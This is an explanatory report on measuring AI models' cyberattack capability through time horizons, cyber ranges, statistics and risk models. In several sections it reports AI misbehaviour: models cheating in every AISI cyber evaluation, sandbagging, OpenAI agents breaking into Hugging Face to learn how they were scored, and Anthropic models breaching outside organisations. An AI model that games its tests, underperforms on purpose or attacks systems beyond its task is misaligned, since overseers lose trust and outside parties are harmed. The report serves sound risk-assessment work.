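A time horizon expresses puzzle results as a length of time. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in its narrow suite. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the others. It then uses the model's success rates to calculate the length of task that the model would complete 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was a task that would take a human expert 16 minutes, though the model itself may be faster or slower.

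In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. The 4.7-month estimate is based on few models, but leaving out any one of them moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Software engineering results from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends, and in May 2026 AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

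By then the suite was close to saturation, the point at which the best models pass a test so often that it no longer separates them. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. The same has happened to CyBench, a widely used public benchmark. Mythos was the first model to complete every task in it, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*.

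When measuring horizons, AISI allows models only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the maximum it allows on its cyber ranges. Without the limit, models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. A low, fixed limit is reasonable for tracking progress over time, because each model works under the same conditions. But AISI acknowledges that the results understate what the models can do, so they would be a poor basis for a decision about release.

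### Cyber ranges

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine many steps into one attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether the model could get in from outside.

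In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. A newer version of the model later succeeded in six of ten attempts. It was also the first to complete "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes that range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which operates physical machinery. The newer version was not a separate product release, so a developer that tests only at launch could miss such an improvement.

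Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. The average step reached is a useful measure when few runs reach the end, but it gives easy and hard steps equal weight.

AISI has also used its tests to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2's results on 70 narrow evaluations were closest to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. The lag in 2025 was six to ten months. AISI cautions that the result does not predict whether open models will match the more recent gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, safeguards on a closed model may protect people for only a few months.

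The Last Ones is easier to attack than most real networks because nobody defends it, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a route to the goal. A successful run therefore shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network once it has access. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network.

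### Zero Energy, a hardened range

AISI then spent five months building a range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's NCSC helped review its design. Zero Energy represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company has separate corporate, management and research networks, a dedicated workstation for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. A model starts without login credentials and has to gain administrative control of the research network.

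On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

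The conditions still favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No security team watched the network or responded to alarms. A Windows protection for login credentials was off because it did not work well with the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. Most importantly, a router configuration error let the models reach internal systems directly, so they began further inside the network than AISI had intended. In the next version, AISI plans to test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

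Other features make the range hard to compare with a real company. It is small and uses no cloud services, whereas most organisations rely on them. It also has no old, neglected systems, which often give real attackers an easy way in. The NCSC suggested that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC also said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. It still advised organisations to review their risk assessments.

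AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. This is convincing as far as elicitation goes, because a larger budget, a better scaffold or human guidance could all improve the results. But the router error and the lack of defenders made the task easier, so the claim is less convincing about real attacks.

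### Trials with human users

The tests described so far measure what a model does on its own. To measure how much it helps a person, researchers would randomly assign people to two groups, give both the same hacking task, let only one group use the model, and compare success rates or completion times. The difference directly measures the model's uplift.

Published trials of this kind are hard to find for cyber capability, and AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. One reason may be that such trials need many people. In the earlier example, the model raised a criminal group's success rate from two per cent to six. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase at the usual level of statistical significance, a trial would need almost 400 participants or teams in each group. Easier tasks with higher success rates would need fewer participants, but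 would resemble real attacks less. Volunteers also differ from criminals, who may have months to spend and strong reasons to persist.

Autonomous tests only partly substitute for measuring how much a model helps a human attacker. A model that fails to complete an attack on its own may still help a skilled person with the step that was holding them up. Even when a model succeeds in a cyber range, its user still has to gain access to a real target and get past the safeguards.

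### How many runs a result needs

The results on The Last Ones come from ten attempts per model. A model's successes vary by chance, as coin tosses do, so three successes in ten do not mean that its long-run success rate is 30 per cent. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of cases, usually 95 per cent. The Wilson interval suits small numbers of attempts. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96, its limits are:

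[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For three successes in ten, *p* is 0.3 and the limits are 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11 to 60 per cent.

| Model | Range | Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
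| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete The Last Ones at least half the time. Ten runs are too few to show whether either version of Mythos Preview meets that threshold. The first version succeeded three times and the newer one six, but both intervals include 50 per cent. Ten runs would be enough only if a model succeeded at most once or at least nine times. If the observed rates stayed the same, it would take about 30 runs to place the first version below the threshold and about 100 to place the newer one above it. At the median costs on Zero Energy, 100 runs would come to between $17,000 and $43,000, a small expense for a company that trains such models.

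Testers can also distribute their runs more carefully, for example with a tool released by AISI that continues testing where the result is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. NIST AI 800-3, a report on statistical methods, recommends statistical models that can account for differences in question difficulty. NIST found that in many cases these models quantify uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, although it used three general benchmarks and none on hacking. No statistical method corrects for differences between a cyber range and real networks. The Wilson interval for GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, covers only repeated runs on Zero Energy, including its faulty router.

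### Turning success rates into a capability level

Many policies call for a single level of capability, whereas a suite of tasks produces a success rate for each tier of difficulty. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes how to convert these rates into a single level. The tester sorts the tasks by difficulty, runs each one several times and plots the success rate for each tier. The curve normally falls from near 100 per cent towards zero as the tasks get harder. The tester chooses a success rate in advance, such as 10 per cent, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses that rate.

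The choice of success rate can decide which of two models counts as more capable. In this invented example, straight lines connect the points on each curve:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Capability at 10% | Capability at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 85% | 40% | 12% | 2% | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Model B | 99% | 95% | 70% | 8% | 0% | 4.0 | 3.3 |

Model A is ahead at the 10 per cent success threshold because it occasionally solves very hard tasks, while Model B is more reliable on moderately hard ones. The lower threshold makes sense when attackers can easily try again, since ten independent attempts at a 10 per cent success rate give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. If a single failed attempt would alert the defenders, the higher threshold is more relevant.

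Irregular treats a model's capability level as half of an assessment and a set of threat models as the other half. The threat models resemble the threat profiles in NIST's misuse draft and list the combinations of abilities that each attack requires. An AI model poses the risk of an attack if it has all the abilities in any one of that attack's combinations. If the concern is an AI agent that attacks large company networks on its own, the ability to write deceptive emails is irrelevant by itself, but the risk changes greatly once the model can also exploit flaws and move from machine to machine. The method depends on a sound ranking of difficulty, but AISI has found that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, yet have no trouble with others that people find hard.

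### NIST's draft practices for benchmarks

NIST has begun to write guidance on how to run and report such tests. On January 30, 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary document for the technical staff of developers, deployers and outside evaluators. The draft covers benchmarks that are run and scored automatically, with practices for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on March 31, and as of early December 2026 NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

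CAISI notes that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation and expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on how reliably AI agents perform. Reliability matters here because a report could list an agent as having solved the range whether it succeeds once in ten runs or every time.

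An international network of government testing bodies produced its own best practices in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026). The document does not cover tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results. It refers readers to other sources, including NIST AI 800-2, for the special problems of testing agents.

### What success and failure establish

A successful run is strong evidence that the model has the ability under the conditions of the test, provided that it succeeded in the way the testers think it did. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers need to read the record of what the model did before they count a success. They also need to judge the success by the conditions the model actually faced. On Zero Energy, a router error let the Astra models start inside the network, so their successes show what they could do from there.

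Failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too few tokens, poor tools or too few attempts. The test may also be at fault. In the evaluation that led to AISI's incident, configuration errors sometimes made agents wrongly conclude that a task had no permitted solution, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. A model could also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tested ten methods for detecting it.

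To justify releasing a model on the grounds that it cannot carry out serious attacks, a developer needs not only a low score but also evidence that skilled testers tried hard with good tools and a generous budget, that the tasks were solvable, and that extra effort had stopped improving the results.

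## Estimating risk from test results

A developer with a sound test result still has to estimate how much harm its model would add, and researchers disagree about how much the result can inform that estimate.

### An objection to cyber evaluations

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues against treating a solved task as direct evidence of risk. It starts from the three standard parts of risk assessment: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it leads to an attack, and estimating the consequences. A team that decides to test exploit-writing has identified a hazard. The model's success rate helps a little in estimating frequency, since criminals have little use for a tool that usually fails. The rest of that estimate depends on whether criminals adopt the tool, and the test provides no information about consequences.

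On this account, attackers are likely to adopt an AI tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more victims at once, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money, seemed to meet most of the conditions for adoption. Researchers had shown that language models could write effective phishing emails, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing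 emails was probably not what limited phishing, though they accept that slow adoption would also explain the figures. They also cite researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of how convincing a model's emails are would not measure the skill that scammers need.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda then assessed one use of AI themselves, the chatbot as a hacker's assistant. They wrote 100 requests for help with small technical tasks and phrased them neutrally, as a system administrator might. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90 to 99 per cent of the requests and answered 33 to 55 per cent correctly. When they stated the malicious purpose, compliance fell to between 64 and 81 per cent. They rated the risk as moderate rather than high because the chatbots sped up known techniques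 but did not enable novices to carry out whole attacks or let criminals operate on a much larger scale.

That was a reasonable rating for those models. But the researchers described each factor in words and had no rule for combining them, so another assessor could accept every description and still rate the risk as low or high. They also named developments that would worry them more, including a much more accurate open-weight model and freely available tools that automate the later stages of a ransomware attack.

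AI models have since moved beyond answering questions, and in 2026 several completed whole attacks on AISI's cyber ranges. There is also evidence that attackers have adopted AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns that Anthropic investigated in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

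These results address the part of the objection about weak models and missing attackers. They don't include the number of attackers, the rate of failed attempts or the total losses, so the argument that capability alone is not risk still holds. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the counterargument that nobody can predict which skills will become dangerous, so researchers should test widely as an early warning. The speed of change since then supports this counterargument, because a moderate rating based on chatbots would have been a poor guide to the agents that criminals were using within the same year.

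### A decision that depends on half a percentage point

In the earlier example, 1,000 attempts a year with a two per cent success rate and $500,000 of damage per success gave $10 million of expected damage. Suppose the developer is now assessing a less capable model and has set a limit of $20 million on total yearly damage. It expects attackers with the model to make 1,500 attempts and succeed in three per cent of them:

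1,500 × 0.03 × $500,000 = $22.5 million

If they succeed in 2.5 per cent, the result is:

1,500 × 0.025 × $500,000 = $18.75 million

The developer would hold back the model in the first case and release it in the second. The limit corresponds to a success rate of about 2.67 per cent.

A trial is unlikely to settle which rate is right, because researchers would need almost 17,000 attempts at each rate to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A year of real attacks would not settle it either. Attackers would succeed about 45 times at the higher rate and 37 or 38 times at the lower one, and chance alone often changes such counts by six or seven.

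The developer therefore has to rely on expert judgement. Suppose three experts put the success rate at 2, 2.5 and 4 per cent, which implies damage of $15 million, $18.75 million and $30 million. Two of these estimates are below the $20 million limit, but the average of all three, $21.25 million, is above it. The developer needs to decide beforehand whether the limit applies to the average or to the probability that damage exceeds $20 million. Otherwise it can choose whichever interpretation permits the release.

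### The six-step method

Murray and colleagues published a method for making such estimates in December 2025. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

The researchers first chose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. Their classifications allow 560 combinations. They discarded those that were rare, unrealistic or nearly identical to others, and those where they expected AI to make little difference. The nine that remained include an amateur who redirects invoice payments, a ransomware group that attacks small businesses, and states that sabotage electricity networks or steal weapons designs.

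The next step is to break each scenario down into the four quantities of the risk calculation: attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage. For the chance of success, the researchers used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving through the network. They assumed that an attack fails if any required tactic fails. The overall chance is then a product, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

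P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | step n−1)

If an attack had ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, its overall chance would be about 35 per cent. Raising one step to 100 per cent would add only about four percentage points. If one step were instead a bottleneck with a 40 per cent chance, a model that raised it to 80 per cent would double the attackers' overall chance.

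The third step is to estimate the baseline risk. For ransomware against small businesses, Murray and colleagues used 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group a year, a 6.4 per cent success rate and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives about $102 million of damage a year. The inputs are rough, because criminals rarely disclose failed attacks and victims often don't report attacks. The researchers made three separate calculations of the number of attempts, which gave 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200, with a plausible range of 75 to 500.

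Experts reviewed the baselines. To check whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified. The expert disputed all three. This is encouraging, although the test involved only one expert and three errors.

The fourth step connects the scenario to test results. The researchers chose two benchmarks from about two dozen: CyBench, which consists of capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and described an AI's capability by the hardest task it could solve.

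The best BountyBench result available to Murray and colleagues was for an OpenAI model that found five flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47 in difficulty, with 1 the easiest. They added up these ranks, which gave 113. Then they added the ranks from 1 upwards, stopping at task 14 (1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105) because the next rank would have taken the total past 113. Their risk estimate therefore treats the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder ones. They acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

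In the fifth step, experts estimate uplift. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The researchers asked them questions such as how likely a criminal group with full access to the AI is to gain entry to the victim's network if a given task is the hardest that the AI can solve. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons at an online workshop and revised their answers. A single scenario involved 50 questions per expert, one for each of ten quantities at each of five levels of difficulty.

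Because such experts are scarce, the researchers questioned human experts only about the ransomware attack on small businesses. For the other scenarios they used simulated experts, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were each told to answer as one of five specialists. They also questioned the simulated experts about the small-business scenario to compare the two sets of answers.

The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each repetition, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for each quantity from the range that this expert considers plausible, and calculates the yearly damage. Using one expert per repetition avoids mixing a pessimist's estimates with an optimist's. The results of 100,000 repetitions form a distribution, which gives the probability that expected damage exceeds a chosen amount, such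 as $1 billion.

Ranges can change a decision even when the best guesses stay the same. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attempts, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the hypothetical developer's experts consider 1,500 attempts most likely but think the number could be anywhere from 1,200 to 3,000. The average is then 1,700. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, using this average instead of the most likely number raises expected damage from $18.75 million to $21.25 million, which is over the limit.

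### Findings from the nine models

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in autumn 2025 increased expected damage above the baseline. An AI able to complete every task in the two benchmarks increased it further. Murray and colleagues separate growth in the number of attacks from growth in their success rate. In the invented example, the number of attempts grows by a factor of 1.5. If the success rate reaches three per cent, it grows by the same factor, so damage grows by a factor of 2.25. Across the nine scenarios, none of the four quantities in the risk calculation was consistently the main cause of the increase, so a developer that estimates only the change in success rate could miss much of it.

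Amateur phishing had the largest relative increase, but the crime figures that Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite give some reason to doubt it. The simulated experts justified their estimates partly by AI's ability to write personalised emails, and that skill may not have been the bottleneck. However, the crime figures do not refute the estimate, because they predate the AI of 2025.

Expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead or slow down attackers. They also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which by itself lowers the average, so at least part of the apparent fall comes from the estimation method.

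The uncertainty is easiest to see in the small-business ransomware scenario. These are the simulated experts' figures, with the 5th percentile, the most likely value and the 95th percentile in each cell:

| Quantity | Best AI of autumn 2025 | AI that completes both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 4 / 12 / 58 | 5 / 18 / 64 |
| Attempts per group a year | 71 / 215 / 588 | 72 / 250 / 712 |
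| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.4% / 1.6% / 15% | 1.3% / 4.4% / 18% |
| Yearly damage | $9 million / $103 million / $1.7 billion | $30 million / $196 million / $2.9 billion |

The most likely damage nearly doubles from one level of AI to the next. But the top of the range for the AI of 2025 is about 200 times the bottom, and the two ranges largely overlap. (The $103 million is not comparable with the $102 million baseline, which the researchers calculated by multiplying single values.) If the hypothetical developer were this uncertain about its attackers' success rate, its damage estimate would range from about $3 million to more than $110 million, and a limit of $20 million would be of little help.

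The true uncertainty is probably even larger. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within six per cent of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower, and the human experts' figure for the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. The human experts weren't always careful. One gave a value for an AI-assisted attack that was only a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

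Murray and colleagues also make two simplifying assumptions that raise their estimates: attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and defenders do not respond to it. Leaving out rare catastrophes lowers the estimates. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and see more promise in comparing scenarios and showing experts where they disagree. Researchers could eventually check the estimates against real losses. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage but yearly losses barely change, they would have good reason to revise it.

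The estimates also go out of date quickly. The method needs benchmarks that the best models cannot yet complete, and Mythos Preview has since completed every task in CyBench. Part of what the researchers treated as hypothetical happened within months. A developer using the method now has to find harder tests and ask the experts new questions.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with arrows that show which nodes depend directly on which others. The builder specifies how likely each value of a node is, given the values of the nodes that point to it. After learning the value of one node, a user can enter it as evidence and recalculate the probabilities for the others.

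Murray and colleagues' ransomware model is a network of this kind. Its arrows lead from the two benchmark results to the success of each step, the number of attackers and the damage. A user enters the hardest task that the AI can solve, or spreads the probability over several tasks if the result is unclear. The network is good for calculating overall risk from a test score, but it doesn't contain enough information to answer other questions, such as how the success of one step changes the chance that another succeeds.

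Jackson and colleagues, who work at the Berkeley center that wrote a profile of the AI RMF, proposed a broader use in January 2026. They want to combine benchmark results, red-teaming and information about real attackers in one network, and update it as new evidence arrives. Using phishing as an example, they examine how AI affects the realism of messages, the choice of victims, the infrastructure behind an attack and the number of attacks, as well as the countermeasures available to defenders. They break these observations into measurable variables and recombine them into an estimate of risk. They aim to show how to build such an estimate and do not propose a definitive limit.

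A much smaller network, with invented numbers, shows how updating works. Let H be the hypothesis that a new model makes phishing far more effective. Once criminals have had time to adopt the model, phishing will cause $30 million of damage a year if H is true and $12 million if it is false. Experts initially give H a probability of 30 per cent, so expected annual damage is 0.3 × $30 million + 0.7 × $12 million = $17.4 million.

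The developer then runs a test, and the model's messages deceive most of the volunteers. The experts believe that such a result has a probability of 80 per cent if H is true and 40 per cent if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of H, where E is the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E) = 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 46%

Expected damage rises to $20.3 million. A year after release, crime reports show no notable increase in phishing. The experts give this outcome a probability of 30 per cent if H is true and 80 per cent if H is false. The same rule then reduces the probability of H to 24 per cent.

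One expert objects that criminals may not have adopted the model yet. The developer adds a node for adoption, with a probability of 50 per cent. Without adoption, a quiet year is equally likely whether H is true or false. This raises the probability of a quiet year if H is true from 30 to 55 per cent, so the crime reports become weaker evidence against H.

| Evidence and assumptions | Probability of H | Expected yearly damage |
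|---|---|---|
| Initial judgement | 30% | $17.4 million |
| After the test | 46% | $20.3 million |
| After the test and a quiet year | 24% | $16.4 million |
| The same, allowing for slow adoption | 37% | $18.7 million |

With a limit of $20 million, the test result alone would have stopped the release, but the later crime reports would have permitted it. The last two rows use the same evidence and differ only in the structure of the network. That difference is the disagreement about phishing that Lukošiūtė and Swanda could not resolve. People who build a network have to state how much the disagreement matters, but resolving it requires data on adoption.

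Larger networks quickly require more estimates than experts can provide. An expert has to make five estimates for a quantity that depends on one benchmark with five levels of difficulty, and 25 if it depends on two such benchmarks. Murray and colleagues therefore linked each quantity to only one benchmark, even where neither was a good match. For example, they used CyBench for ransom negotiations because it includes cryptography tasks and encryption affects a victim's willingness to pay.

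### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Goemans and colleagues (2024) proposed one for cyber capability in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Its top-level claim is that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable cyber risk. The developer divides this into narrower claims about particular ways of causing harm, chooses test tasks that stand in for the necessary skills, and cites the model's failures on those tasks as evidence.

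A risk model follows the order of events in an attack. Murray and colleagues regard it as complementary to a safety case, which is structured as an argument, because a developer can use risk estimates to support claims in that argument, such as the claim that the developer has identified and estimated all the key hazards.

The 2024 template applies only to a model that fails the tests, so a developer could hardly use it for GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded on Zero Energy. The argument for such a model has to depend on safeguards. According to Murray and colleagues, Barrett and colleagues proposed a safety case in 2025 that combines evidence about threats and safeguards to produce a numerical estimate of risk. Murray and colleagues also report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to include safety cases in their research and governance frameworks.

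Suppose the developer in the earlier example wants to argue that selling its exploit-writing model with safeguards adds less than $5 million of damage a year. It has to defend at least four claims: that its scenarios cover nearly all of the risk, that its testers brought out the model's full ability, that the safeguards stop nine criminal groups in ten, and that a successful attack costs about $500,000. If the developer is 95 per cent confident in each claim and the claims are independent, its confidence that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident in all four, it would need to be almost 99 per cent confident in each. Its confidence in the safeguards would probably be well below that, because the red team in the example obtained six working exploits from the protected model in two weeks.

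Assuming independence can also make a safety case look too strong. Suppose a developer has two safeguards, a filter and a monitoring team, and each fails to stop a particular attack ten per cent of the time. Both fail one per cent of the time if the failures are independent, but up to ten per cent of the time if the trick that defeats the filter also hides the attack from the monitoring team. The developer writes the case and wants to release the model, so it has little incentive to look for such a trick. An outside reviewer does have an incentive to look, and a safety case at least gives the reviewer a list of claims to challenge.

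### Harm without a human attacker

So far, all of these estimates have started with a person who wants to do harm, but models have also exceeded their tasks without a criminal user directing them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scoring them. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

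The misuse calculation gives the wrong answer here. With no attackers, it gives no attempts and no damage, however capable the model is. A separate calculation could start from the developer's own use of the model:

expected yearly damage = runs × chance that a run exceeds its task × chance that containment fails × damage per incident

Suppose a developer carries out 100,000 runs a year, the model exceeds its task in one run in 10,000, containment fails in a fifth of those cases, and each incident costs $500,000. The developer would then expect two incidents and $1 million of damage a year. Cyber capability affects how often containment fails, because a model that is good at exploiting weaknesses is more likely to get out of its test environment. It is a poor guide to how often the model exceeds its task, which depends on how the model pursues its goals. AISI found cheating in all of its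 cyber evaluations, which suggests that models exceed their tasks at a rate that is not negligible, but cheating within a test is much more common than an attack on an outside company.

The average also doesn't show that incidents can happen together. A single configuration error can affect hundreds of runs at once, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack worked together. An average of two incidents a year could therefore mean many quiet years and then a very bad one. A developer that assumes the risk in each run is independent would underestimate the worst case.

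The published risk models cover this path only in part. Murray and colleagues intend their method to apply to loss of control over AI as well as to misuse, and their estimates for the steps of a break-in could be useful for both. But loss of control has no baseline without AI, so the developer cannot start from historical crime figures and add an uplift. The nine cyber scenarios that Murray and colleagues modeled all have human attackers. Experts had suggested to the team that an AI agent might itself become the attacker, but the team considered it acceptable to concentrate on familiar attacks because new kinds would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

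The July incidents happened about seven months later. The judgement may still have been right in financial terms, since ordinary cybercrime causes losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But the omission matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to test a model. In the earlier table, a model that stayed in the laboratory added no damage only because the calculation left out theft and accidents. Checks on customers would not have prevented the July incidents, because the developers had started the runs themselves.

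## The thresholds developers use

Estimates of the harm from AI-assisted attacks can span a factor of 200, so few developers base their decisions on them directly. Most instead publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which mitigations, and check each new model against it. Companies differ in how they word these frameworks and in what they mean by a threshold.

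### Hazard, capability, risk and compute

A hazard threshold describes what attackers or a model could do in the world at the point where serious harm becomes feasible. A capability threshold is the level of model performance that a developer takes as a sign that the model has reached a hazard threshold. A risk threshold is a stated level of likelihood and harm above which the developer does not accept an activity. A training-compute threshold is the amount of computation used in training above which a model gets extra scrutiny, whatever it can do.

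The developer of the invented exploit-writing model could set one of each:

| Threshold | Invented example | What the developer has to know | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A ransom gang with no exploit writer of its own can break into ordinary company servers | How real gangs would use the model | Unclear |
| Capability | The model solves half of the 60 exploit tasks | A test score | Crossed (55 per cent) |
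| Risk | The model adds $5 million of expected damage a year | Attackers, attempts, success rate and damage | Not crossed if sold with safeguards ($2 million), crossed with open weights ($35 million) |
| Training compute | Training took more than 10²⁵ operations | The size of the model and of its training data | Not crossed (6 × 10²⁴) |

These results are compatible. Developers use the capability threshold to determine when they need safeguards, and the risk threshold to help judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

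A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter (a numerical value in the model) per token of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, when there is no model to test, but it doesn't reflect what the model learned or what better tools later allow it to do. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements in autumn 2024. The experts disagreed most about whether any threshold should depend on training compute, but they widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

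InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on December 1 that OpenAI wants shared limits on capability based partly on another general measure, perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' values are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those gains matter a great deal for hacking, which takes many steps, so a limit on perplexity would be a poor substitute for a cyber test.

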